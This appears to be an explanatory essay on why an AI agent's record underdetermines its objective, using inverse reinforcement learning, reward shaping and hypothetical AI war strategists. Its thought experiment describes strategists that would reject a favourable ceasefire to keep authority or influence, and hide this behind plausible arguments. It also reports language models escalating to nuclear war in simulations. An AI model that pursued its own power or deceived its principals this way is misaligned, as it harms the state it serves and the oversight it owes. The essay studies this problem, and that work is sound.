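# Why Observed Behavior Underdetermines an AI Agent's True Objectives

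## The strategist, its record and its objective

An agent's behavior underdetermines its objective when several different objectives would have led it to behave the same way. Economists face this problem when they infer what workers want from the jobs they take, and machine-learning researchers face it when they infer what a driver cares about from recordings of traffic. Suppose an AI system that advises a state on war has planned twelve campaigns, and the state has won them all. This record doesn't establish that the system shares the state's objective, because a system with a different objective could have planned the same campaigns.

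That conclusion uses a short list of facts to infer something nobody has observed. The system is a strategist, meaning an AI system that recommends or makes strategic or operational decisions in a conflict. The facts form its record, a finite list of the situations it has faced, what it chose in each and what followed. The inference is about the strategist's objective, which is what it is trying to bring about. People care about the objective mostly because of off-record situations, the ones the record does not contain. Many objectives can fit the same record, and some of them lead to very different decisions in off-record situations.

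### What a record contains

Military exercises already produce records of this kind. In September 2025 the US Air Force ran an experiment in Las Vegas called DASH 3, in which AI tools and human operators proposed courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, evaluators judged 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, against 48% of the humans' plans. The comparison somewhat favors the machine because, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the organizers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training, and the best tool's developers had tidied all the briefing data for it. For the question of aims, though, the score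 matters less than what each entry records, which is a problem, a plan and a verdict on whether the plan would work. A plan for protecting the ship would get the same verdict whatever the reason for wanting the ship protected.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, 329 turns in all. On every turn, each model announced an intention and then privately chose an action from a ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, mostly because of its restraint. It won six of its eight games with a deadline, and escalated far higher in them. In two of the deadline games, Gemini 3 Flash cited GPT-5.2's pattern of bluffing and holding back, and forecast that it would stop short of a nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 then chose a nuclear campaign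 in one game and a final nuclear warning in the other, and the simulation's accident rule turned both into all-out war.

GPT-5.2 may have had the same aim in the open-ended games as in those with a deadline. Avoiding defeat with as little violence as possible, for example, could fit its behavior in both if it also misjudged its opponents in the open-ended games, and Payne does find that it underestimated their aggression. The same ambiguity appears elsewhere in Payne's data. No model ever picked any of the ladder's eight conceding options, and Payne suggests two explanations that both fit those choices. Training may make capitulation hard to learn, or the models may reason that any concession would ruin their reputation.

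### Four strategists and a ceasefire

Imagine four strategists with identical records. Each has fought the same campaigns, given the same advice and won.

The state-serving strategist wants to achieve the state's political aims with as little loss as possible. The victory-seeking strategist wants victories for their own sake. The authority-seeking strategist wants resources and authority, and it has noticed that winning commanders get more of both. The consultation-seeking strategist wants governments to keep consulting it, and they keep consulting advisers who win.

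While the war goes on, all four have reason to plan well. Forces News' *Nato wargame trains army of AI agents to counter Russian aggression* reports that in a NATO wargame set in the High North, an AI agent recommended pulling a radar aircraft back from a Russian bomber and destroyer and putting it under the air cover of a British warship. Any of the four would have recommended the same, because none of them gains anything by losing the aircraft.

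Now the enemy offers a ceasefire on terms that give the state everything it went to war for. The state-serving strategist recommends accepting. The victory-seeking strategist recommends refusing, because there are battles left to win. The authority-seeking strategist also recommends refusing, because peace means smaller budgets and the end of emergency powers. So does the consultation-seeking strategist, because in peacetime it would no longer be consulted. These last two would presumably justify refusing with a plausible argument about the enemy's bad faith.

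The example relies on an old definition of strategy. M.L.R. Smith's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026) treats strategy as a calculation relating ends and means in pursuit of political objectives. Under this definition, only the state-serving strategist is doing strategy for the state. The other three pursue as an end in itself something that normally serves the political end.

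*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) names the two kinds of situation by comparing a true goal with a proxy goal that usually calls for the same behavior. A situation is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. Otherwise it is distinguishing. In the paper's example, a mouse is in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. "Go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" call for the same behavior when the cheese is there, but not when it is elsewhere. The campaigns in the record are non-distinguishing and the ceasefire is distinguishing, so a thirteenth campaign like the first twelve would not help anyone choose among the four candidate objectives.

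### The decision process behind the example

To state the problem exactly, researchers usually model the agent's task as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the standard definition, and a very small war is enough of an example to illustrate its parts.

The war can be in one of three situations. In *campaign*, an enemy army is in the field. In *offer*, the army is still there, but its government has proposed the ceasefire. In *peace*, the war is over for good. The actions are to attack, to wait and, when there is an offer, to accept it. The dynamics are the probabilities with which actions lead from one situation to the next. An attack always wins the battle, and it leads to *offer* with probability 0.1 and to *campaign* with probability 0.9. Waiting leaves the situation unchanged, and accepting leads to *peace*.

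A reward function $R$ gives a number to each step, according to the situation and the action. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less; take 0.9, so that a reward one turn away counts for nine-tenths of the same reward now. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action for every situation, including those the agent never meets. The value of a policy from a starting situation $s_0$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

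$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, \pi(s_t))\right]$$

An optimal policy has the highest value attainable from every situation.

Give the state-serving strategist a reward of 100 for accepting the ceasefire, −1 for each attack (battles cost lives and money) and 0 for everything else. If it attacks until an offer comes and then accepts, the value $V$ of being in *campaign* satisfies

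$$V = -1 + 0.9\,(0.9V + 0.1 \times 100)$$

which gives about 42. Waiting a turn before attacking would be worth only nine-tenths of that, about 38, so it attacks. In *offer*, accepting is worth 100 and another attack is worth 42, so it accepts.

The victory-seeking strategist gets 1 for each attack, since every attack wins a battle, and 0 otherwise. Attacking forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which comes to 10. Accepting is worth 0, so the strategist attacks in both *campaign* and *offer*.

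The other two strategists also get 1 for each attack and 0 otherwise, if each victory brings a fixed amount of new authority and the command asks for a plan only when it means to attack. In a model this coarse, three of the four strategists have the same reward function. Separating them would take a model with more situations, such as a victory that brings no new powers, or a defeat after which the worried command asks for more advice than before.

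All four would then have produced the same record of twelve attacks in *campaign*. The lack of an offer in that record is not odd, since the chance that twelve attacks in a row bring none is 0.9 to the twelfth power, or about 28%.

Engineers do build military systems this way. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army prototype that trains simulated infantry squads to propose courses of action. A situation could be a set of friendly and enemy positions, and an action could be a step or a shot. For the mission "attack to destroy", the reward table gives 5 for eliminating the enemy unit and −5 for losing the friendly squad, with 0.45 for each enemy death, −0.50 for each friendly death and tiny amounts for moving toward or away from the enemy. Corbett wrote the table and can read it, but someone who saw only the squad's movements would have to infer the rewards from them.

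### Working backwards from choices to rewards

Inferring an objective from behavior is the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell address the reverse problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. In one case they consider, the observer knows the whole policy. In the other, which they call more realistic, the observer has only a finite set of trajectories, or sequences of situations and actions. A strategist's record belongs to the second case. Ng and Russell assume the observer knows the situations, actions, dynamics and discount factor, and lacks only the reward.

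Ng and Russell called the main problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same behavior optimal. They also assume that the behavior is optimal, but an actual planner, the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy, may not produce optimal behavior.

Even a military record, which includes results, doesn't show the strategist's rewards. The data described in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) contain situations, actions and next situations, but never rewards, and a victory is a next situation. The record can show that the enemy army broke on the third day, but not what that was worth to the strategist, or whether it was worth anything except as a step toward something else, so counting victories as rewards assumes the objective we are trying to infer.

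Ng and Russell favor inferring the reward function over copying the policy because the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as Jordan Alexander quotes them in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. A policy copied from the twelve campaigns specifies attacking in *campaign* but gives no action for *offer*. With a reward function and the dynamics, we can work out the action for *offer* too.

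Knowing the objective also helps predict what the strategist will do when the dynamics change. Arora and Doshi point out that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless while the reward function carries over. In the small war, if the enemy government falls to a faction that will never offer terms, the victory-seeking strategist goes on attacking. The state-serving strategist stops, because each attack now lowers its reward by 1 and gains nothing, while waiting leaves its reward unchanged. (With these numbers it stops as soon as the chance of an offer falls below 1 in 90.) A policy copied from its record would wrongly keep attacking, because the situation is still *campaign*, in which it attacked twelve times out of twelve.

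Kang mentions marketing analysts who study purchase histories to predict how customers will respond to a new offer. A government trying to predict what its strategist will advise when the enemy proposes terms faces much the same problem, but with less data and higher stakes.

### Competent, well-behaved and on our side

Three claims about a strategist require different evidence: that it is competent, that it has behaved well so far, and that it has the objective its admirers want. People who admire its record tend to treat these as one claim.

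Competence is the ability to find actions that achieve a given aim. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a demanding form of it: an agent is robustly capable if its policy is optimal under every distributional shift, meaning every change in the probabilities that govern its environment. Even then, a policy is optimal only relative to a utility function. All four strategists could be robustly capable, each for its own utility function, and still disagree about the ceasefire.

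Contests are a good way to measure competence. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes one that the US Marine Corps scheduled to run from December 1, 2026 to April 1, 2027, in which human players face an autonomous agent in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The results should show a good deal about how well the agent fights, but they will not show much about how it would treat an offer of peace unless the scenarios include one.

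The claim that a strategist has behaved well so far is only about its record. An auditor can check it by asking whether the state approved of each choice, or would have approved with full information. The claim can be true of all four strategists. It is also a sensible basis for some kinds of trust. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a DASH 3 operator who was skeptical at first, told Henley that seeing roughly "80% solutions" from the tools had increased her trust in them. She trusted them to give her a useful starting point for her own planning, which she had seen them do.

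To say that the strategist has the right objective is to make a claim about what it would do in situations outside its record as well as those in it, and neither competence nor good conduct so far establishes that claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a simple case. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. An observer of the training runs would have called the agent competent and well behaved, and would probably have said that its goal was to get the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent could still find its way through the level, but it ignored the coin and went to the old spot.

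A record of defeats also doesn't prove that a strategist's aims differ from the state's. A strategist with exactly the state's aims may lose because it is bad at war or unlucky. A government would be right to replace it, even though it isn't disloyal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues borrow the AI researcher Paul Christiano's distinction between two ways an agent can fail in a new situation. In a benign failure, the agent behaves incompetently, while in a malign failure it capably pursues an unintended objective. An incompetent strategist might misread the ceasefire terms, and a careful official could catch the mistake. The victory-seeking strategist would read them correctly and use all the skill that won twelve campaigns to keep the war going.

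## Why a finite record fits many objectives

An objective is a candidate if every choice in the record would have been a best choice under it. The four strategists' objectives are all candidates for the record of twelve campaigns. So are infinitely many others, as can be proved in a few lines.

### Rewards that fit any behavior

Start with a strategist that doesn't care what happens. Its reward function gives the same number $c$ to every step, so whatever it does, its discounted sum of rewards is

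$$c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

If a reward function assigns the same reward to every outcome, every policy is optimal, including one that attacks twelve times in a row. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no experiment can rule this reward function out, because an agent indifferent to outcomes may behave exactly as an agent with real aims would.

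An observer who sees twelve attacks in a row can rule out an indifferent strategist only by assuming something about how it breaks ties. A strategist that tossed a coin between the two actions in *campaign* would produce that record only once in 4,096 tries. But one that always took the first option on the list would produce it every time if that option was to attack.

Another kind of reward function fits without any ties. Take a policy $\pi$, however strange, and give a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ prescribes and 0 for doing anything else:

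$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

We call this the indicator reward for $\pi$. An agent that follows $\pi$ collects 1 at every step, for a total of 10 with the small war's discount factor, and no discounted sum of ones and zeros can be larger. An agent that departs from $\pi$ once, at the first step, gets 9. So $\pi$ is the only optimal policy. The policy can be as odd as we like. For example, it could attack in *campaign* and then wait forever in *offer* without fighting or making peace.

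Because too many reward functions fit the observed behavior, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* suggests choosing one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This heuristic rules out constant rewards, under which all policies do equally well. It is much less useful for ruling out indicator rewards, under which each departure from the observed behavior loses a full point.

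### What twelve attacks establish

Ng and Russell also described the complete set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. In the version that Amin and Singh restate, reward depends only on the situation, and $\pi$ is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Here $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ are tables of the probabilities of moving from one situation to another under the policy $\pi$ and the action $a$. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ lists the value of each situation to an agent that follows $\pi$. The condition therefore means that switching to $a$ for one step would not lead to a better situation on average, wherever the agent starts. It is one linear inequality for each situation and each alternative action, and a reward of zero everywhere satisfies them all.

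In the small war, reward depends on the action as well. The record covers one situation, *campaign*, with one alternative to attacking, which is waiting. Comparing the two gives a single inequality:

$$R(\text{attack}) - R(\text{wait}) + 0.09\,(V_{\text{offer}} - V_{\text{campaign}}) \ge 0$$

The two $V$s are the values of being in each situation under the best policy. The 0.09 is the 0.1 chance that an attack brings an offer, multiplied by the discount factor.

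For the state-serving strategist, the left side is −1 + 0.09 × (100 − 42), or about 4.2. The battle itself has negative value for it, but it fights because it hopes for an offer. For the victory-seeking strategist, an offer is worth no more than a campaign, so the second term is 0 and the left side is 1, which comes entirely from the battle. For the indifferent strategist, the left side is 0, which is just enough for it to fight.

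Each of the twelve attacks yields this same inequality, so another thousand attacks in *campaign* would add nothing.

### Counting the policies that remain

Amin and Singh treat an observed sequence of choices as a partial policy. A reward function is consistent with the partial policy if at least one way of completing it is optimal for that reward function.

Suppose the record doesn't cover ten situations, each with three options. Then there are $3^{10}$, or 59,049, ways to complete the policy. Each completed policy matches the record and is the only optimal policy for its own indicator reward. So at least 59,049 reward functions, each with a different optimal policy, fit the record perfectly.

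Suppose the ceasefire is one of the ten off-record situations, and the strategist can accept, attack or wait. Exactly 19,683 of the policies choose each option, so counting policies gives us no reason to expect one option over another. If we then watch the strategist decide about the ceasefire, we can rule out two-thirds of the policies. The remaining 19,683 still divide evenly among the three options in each of the other nine situations. A real war has far more than twenty off-record situations, and even twenty would allow about 3.5 billion policies.

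These counts are not probabilities, so the 59,049 policies need not be equally likely. Someone who knows how engineers built the strategist may have good reason to think most of them absurd, but that reason comes from knowing the engineering rather than from observing the twelve campaigns.

### Choices among sure outcomes give only a ranking

Economists found a similar limit in revealed preference theory, which infers what people want from what they choose. In 1967, Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases at known prices fits some well-behaved utility function if and only if the purchases are consistent with one another. A shopper's purchases would be inconsistent if she bought basket A on a day when basket B cost less, and B on a day when A cost less.

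Afriat's proof constructs a utility function from the purchases, but not necessarily the shopper's own. Any function that ranks all possible baskets in the same order as the shopper's would have led to the same purchases. So consistent choices among sure outcomes determine at most a ranking, and a short list of choices may not even determine that.

A ranking of outcomes isn't enough to predict decisions in war. Suppose a war can end in victory, settlement or defeat. One strategist gives these outcomes utilities of 3, 2.5 and 1, and another gives them 10, 2 and 1. Both strategists rank the outcomes in the same order, so they would make the same choice between any two offered for certain.

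Now suppose the choice is between a settlement and a final offensive that is equally likely to end in victory or defeat. The first strategist values the offensive at (3 + 1)/2 = 2, less than the 2.5 it assigns to a settlement, so it recommends settling. The second values the offensive at (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5, well above the 2 it assigns to a settlement, so it recommends the offensive. The first would recommend the offensive only if the chance of victory were above 75%, while the second would recommend it at any chance above one in nine.

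A record that contains gambles can reveal more. If a strategist turned down an offensive at even odds, it doesn't have the second set of utilities. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as though it maximized expected utility, and that a full set of such choices determines the utilities apart from their zero point and unit. But an observer can infer utilities this way only if they know what odds the agent had in mind. A strategist that gambled may have wanted victory very badly, or it may have thought victory more likely than the state did.

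### A utility function for twitching

An argument about dangerous AI also used the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. In this argument, an agent with inconsistent preferences can pay money and get nothing in return, so a very capable agent would remove its inconsistencies. It would then behave as an expected utility maximizer, and therefore as something that pursues a goal and is hard to stop.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to the last step. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) restates his objection that any behavior maximizes some utility function if the function may depend on the entire history of the world so far. For example, a creature that lies on the ground and twitches perfectly maximizes the function that gives 1 for whatever it actually does after each history and 0 for anything else. We therefore learn nothing about an agent's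 behavior from being told that it maximizes expected utility. Shah adds that in a world without chance, the theorem's conditions require only a consistent ranking of histories, and we can always rank the history that happened above the ones that didn't.

Shah's function is the indicator reward with histories in place of situations. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) had used a similar function in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* to show that some reward function would make an agent behave as its user intends. Let $H$ be the set of histories in which the agent does so. The function rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to $H$, so an optimal policy stays within $H$. They noted that this doesn't show whether a system could learn such a reward from a reasonable amount of data. The construction works just as well if $H$ is a set of histories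 in which the agent betrays its user.

One of that paper's authors noticed that Shah's version needs a correction when the agent's decisions can come to an end. In the small war, suppose the strategist retires once it accepts a ceasefire and earns nothing afterward, and take the policy "attack in *campaign*, accept in *offer*". Under the plain indicator reward, accepting earns a total of 1. A strategist that refuses and goes on attacking forever earns 0 in every *offer* but 1 in every *campaign*, which is worth 8.1 from the moment it refuses. Refusing is therefore optimal, even though the reward function was meant to make accepting optimal.

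The remedy is to stop all reward after the first deviation, so the agent earns 1 only while its whole history agrees with the policy. Refusing is then worth 0 and accepting is worth 1. Shah replied that he had been assuming a process that never ends, and that either version works in that case.

### Why critics call the result empty

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's logic but objects that such utility functions predict nothing. Explaining a robot's twitching by a desire for exactly those twitches is like explaining a misfortune by saying that a witch did it. Fernandez would call a system goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as pursuing a goal. For example, we predict a chess program's moves by asking which move would help it win. A robot that only twitches doesn't meet this test, because a program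 that prints "twitch" over and over is shorter than one that simulates the world and looks for the robot's favorite twitch, and it predicts just as well. Shah wasn't satisfied with this definition as a basis for worrying about AI, because many people's best model of their laptop is that it is pursuing some goal.

The theory that the strategist "wanted to make those twelve attacks" has the same defect, since it doesn't predict a thirteenth decision. "It wants victories" and "it wants what the state wants" both do. Choosing one because it is simpler would require a further assumption.

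Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of the argument Shah attacked, replied that Shah had overlooked how agents come about. An agent might prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. A trader can swap its apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for the original apple, leaving it three cents poorer. We could say that the agent wanted precisely that sequence of trades. But reinforcement learning usually rewards an agent for later outcomes, and strategies that run in circles score poorly. Yudkowsky expects training to eliminate preferences for elaborate histories long before they could matter.

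Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thinks this is a good argument but a different one from the theorem. In his view, the case for danger must first give a reason why the agent cares about outcomes, and only then do the consequences follow. Training on outcomes is one such reason, and developers already train models that way, but it could still fail. Byrnes imagines a class of students in a pretend stock market who don't care about the pretend money and only want prices to match their favorite funny numbers. They would leave easy profits untaken all day. Another participant in the discussion replied that these students would soon run out of money, and that more consistent traders would then dominate the market.

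Grace replies that the demand for consistency can be informative without excluding any behavior, because it can make some behaviors likelier than others. She also argues that an agent isn't consistent just because an observer can describe it that way. Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays a dollar more than at the start for classes the membership doesn't let them attend. Perhaps the assistant just likes agreeing to things. But if it really wants the user to have both money and a good membership, and weighs these differently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change, and its behavior would change too.

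Grace guesses that such changes usually make an agent more goal-directed, but does not claim to know how strong the pressure is, since humans are still inconsistent. Shah thinks that people are likely to build goal-directed systems, but he disputes that a theorem proves it.

### Restricting objectives to outcomes

If the critics are right that we may assume a strategist cares only about outcomes, some policies can no longer be uniquely optimal. Suppose reward in the small war depends only on which of the three situations the war is in. Attacking in *campaign* is then strictly better than waiting only if *offer* is worth more than *campaign*, because the only change an attack there can bring is an offer. Attacking in *offer* is strictly better than waiting only if *campaign* is worth more than *offer*. These can't both be true, so no reward function of this kind makes "always attack" the only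 optimal policy, although an indicator reward did.

Unfortunately, the victory-seeking strategist also always attacks, and wanting victories is not an artificial objective. Restricting objectives to outcomes excludes it only because the descriptions of the three situations omit whether anyone has just won a battle. If we add that fact to each description, wanting victories counts as an objective about outcomes again. But if we also add a complete log of the strategist's past choices, so do the artificial objectives. Restricting objectives to outcomes therefore requires a judgment about what counts as an outcome.

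A sensible list for a war might include political aims achieved, lives lost, battles won, budgets, legal powers and meetings with ministers, and would leave out the log. This rules out an objective such as "choose exactly these options in exactly these ten situations", along with nearly all of the 59,049. The four strategists' objectives remain, because everything they want is on the list.

The pressure toward consistency doesn't distinguish the four either. Each has a stable ranking of outcomes, so a trader couldn't take three cents from any of them through a cycle of trades. Grading them on the results of the twelve campaigns wouldn't distinguish them, because all of them won.

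Mixtures of the four reward functions also fit the record. Consider those that give weight $w$ to the state-serving reward function and $1 - w$ to the victory-seeking one. An attack then earns $1 - 2w$, and accepting the ceasefire earns $100w$. For every $w$ from 0 to 1, the best policy attacks in *campaign*, so all of these infinitely many objectives fit the record. In *offer*, attacking forever is worth $10(1 - 2w)$, which exceeds $100w$ when $w$ is below one-twelfth. Two strategists with weights of 0.05 and 0.15 on the state's aims would therefore act identically in all twelve campaigns, but the first would refuse the ceasefire and the second would accept it.

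## Different reward functions that produce the same best decisions

The strategists with weights of 0.05 and 0.15 on the state's aims would disagree about the first ceasefire offer, so a longer record would probably let us tell them apart. Suppose instead that we know the strategist's whole policy, including what it would do in situations it has never met, and that we know the policy is optimal. Many reward functions would still fit. Some differ only in scale, as miles and kilometers do, while others lead to different decisions once the strategist gets an option it didn't have before.

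### Crossing a river

A strategist commands an army on one bank of a river. The army can cross and take a bridgehead on the far side, and from there it can go on to win the war. The three situations are *front*, *bridgehead* and *victory*. In the first two, the strategist can advance or hold, and advancing always moves the army to the next situation. The strategist's policy is to advance in both.

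Assume for the moment that reward depends only on the situation. Each turn at the front gives $r_F$, each turn at the bridgehead gives $r_B$, and each turn of victory, which lasts forever, gives $r_V$. With a discount factor of 0.9, the three situations are worth

$$V_F = r_F + 0.9\,r_B + 8.1\,r_V, \qquad V_B = r_B + 9\,r_V, \qquad V_V = 10\,r_V$$

to a strategist that follows the policy. By Ng and Russell's condition, holding for one step must not lead anywhere better. Holding leaves the army where it is, so victory must be worth at least as much as the bridgehead, and the bridgehead at least as much as the front. In terms of the rewards, this comes to

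$$r_V \ge r_B \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1\,r_B + 0.9\,r_V \ge r_F$$

Complete knowledge of the policy establishes these two inequalities about the three numbers, and nothing else.

Amin and Singh trace the ambiguity that remains to three sources. One is the trivial reward function of the indifferent strategist. Another is rescaling. If we multiply all the rewards by a positive number $\alpha$ and then add a constant $c$, every plan's total grows by the factor $\alpha$ and then by the same $c/(1-\gamma)$, so the best plan stays the best in any environment. (Adding a constant is safe only because the process never ends. If victory ended the war, an extra point per turn would be a reason to put victory off.)

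Amin and Singh remove this freedom by rescaling the rewards to run from 0 to 1. They subtract the smallest reward from each one and divide by the gap between the largest and the smallest, which turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). They prove that two reward functions of this kind lead to the same behavior in every environment exactly when this rescaling turns them into the same list.

Fixing the units still leaves many possible reward functions in the river example. With victory set to 1, either the front gets 0 and the bridgehead gets anything from 0 to 1, or the bridgehead gets 0 and the front gets anything from 0 to 0.9. This freedom remains because one policy can be optimal under reward functions that really are different. Amin and Singh call this remaining source of ambiguity experimental unidentifiability, because a different experiment could reduce it. They call the ambiguity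 from trivial rewards and rescaling representational unidentifiability, which no experiment removes.

Three strategists with different reward functions follow exactly the same policy until they get a new option at the front, a direct assault that either wins the war at once or fails and leaves the army where it was. The first cares only about victory, with rewards of 0, 0 and 1 for front, bridgehead and victory, and prefers the assault to the crossing if the assault's chance of success is above 47%. The second much prefers the front to the bridgehead, with rewards of 0.8, 0 and 1, and would try the assault at any chance above 9%. The third likes the bridgehead nearly as much as victory, with rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1, and would want a chance above 91%.

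### Potential shaping

In the small war, reward depended on what the strategist did as well as on where things stood. Once reward attaches to steps in this way, another kind of change leaves the best policies alone. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how it works. Choose any potential function $\Phi$, which gives a number to each situation, and replace the reward $R$ for a step from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ by

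$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential shaping. The agent gets a credit for entering a situation and gives it back on leaving.

Go back to the river, but now let victory end the war. The step that wins gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. For the potential, take 0 at the front, 5 at the bridgehead and 0 at victory. (A situation that ends the process must have a potential of 0, because the agent never leaves it to give the credit back.)

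| Step | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold at the front | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 | 0 |
| Take the bridgehead | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 | 4.5 |
| Hold at the bridgehead | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 5 | −0.5 |
| Win from the bridgehead | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 | −4 |

Under the rewards in the last column, the strategist's best play is still to advance and win, although someone who read only that column would conclude that it likes crossing rivers and dislikes winning wars. At the bridgehead, winning at once is worth −4. Holding for a turn and then winning is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = −4.1, and holding forever is worth −5. At the front, crossing and then winning is worth 4.5 − 3.6 = 0.9, which is better than the 0 for staying put.

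The credits cancel. Over a whole course of events, the shaping terms add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

because each later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving only the potential of the starting situation $s_0$. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every plan that starts from the bridgehead by 5, the good plans and the bad ones alike, and it doesn't change the value of any plan that starts from the front. Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, points out that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal for the same reason.

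Some potentials make the objective hard to recognize. Suppose $\Phi$ equals each situation's value under the original reward, which is 0.9 at the front and 1 at the bridgehead. Taking the bridgehead and winning now both give a reward of 0, while holding gives −0.09 at the front and −0.1 at the bridgehead. This strategist gains nothing from victory and only avoids penalties for delay, but it makes the same decisions.

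Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive number are the only changes guaranteed to preserve an agent's best decisions.

### When the army can withdraw

Now engineers bring up boats, so the army can withdraw from the bridgehead to the front. The original reward function gives 0 for withdrawing. To match it, the shaped function would have to give 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5, which cancels the credit for the bridgehead. Suppose the shaped function gives 0 instead.

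The strategist can now collect 4.5 for crossing, go back at no cost and cross again. Starting from the front, the value $V$ of doing this forever satisfies

$$V = 4.5 + 0.9\,(0 + 0.9\,V)$$

which gives about 23.7. At the bridgehead, withdrawing is worth nine-tenths of that, about 21.3, while winning is worth −4. So the strategist takes the bridgehead and abandons it, over and over, and never wins the war. The reward for withdrawing doesn't even have to be as high as 0. Anything above −4.81 makes withdrawing better than winning.

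Before the boats arrived, this strategist behaved exactly like one that cares only about victory. Neither had yet had to choose whether to withdraw, so their behavior was consistent with any reward for withdrawing.

Klassen quotes a 1998 paper by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who were training an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters. The slides include a small model of this mistake. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a bonus of 3 raises the reward for each step toward the goal to 2. A step forward and a step back then earn a total of 1. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth for long enough collects more than it would get for reaching the goal. A bonus based on a proper potential also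 subtracts 3 for each step back, so the round trip totals −2, as it did without the bonus.

Lowering the discount factor can cause a similar problem, even without boats. The shaped rewards in the table cancel only at the discount factor we used to compute them. If we keep those rewards but lower the discount factor below 0.875, delaying victory becomes better than winning, so the strategist crosses the river and stays at the bridgehead forever. With the original rewards, it would go straight on to win at any discount factor above 0.

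### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Whether ambiguity about the reward function matters depends on how the observer plans to use the inferred reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a precise condition. Data are sufficient for a given use if any two reward functions that would have produced the same data also give the same result in that use. The ambiguity is then harmless for that use, even if infinitely many reward functions fit the data.

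An observer can use either column of the table to predict the next crossing at a river without boats. Once there are boats, the reward for withdrawing matters too. An observer who inferred the shaped rewards and filled in a 0 for withdrawing would expect a strategist that only wants victory to dither at the river forever, while one who inferred the original rewards would expect a strategist that does dither to win.

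In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish between inferring an agent's preferences to imitate it and inferring them to understand what motivates it. For imitation, it doesn't much matter whether the inferred preferences are the agent's own, so long as they help the imitation, but for understanding it matters a great deal. For example, a state that wants a copy of its strategist for the same kind of war only needs imitation, but it needs to understand the strategist's motives when deciding whether to let the strategist handle peace talks.

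In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) connect this problem to Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of economic forecasting, which pointed out that people's decision rules change when government policy changes. Cao and colleagues argue that to predict an agent's behavior in a changed environment, we may need to know the specific rewards it faces, not just some reward function that reproduces its past behavior.

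Amin and Singh treat reward functions that produce the same best decisions in every environment as different representations of the same incentives. It would be a mistake to insist on distinguishing them further. This seems right for a strategist too, because if two objectives lead to the same decisions in every possible war, a government has no practical reason to ask which is the real one.

### Noisy choices reveal more

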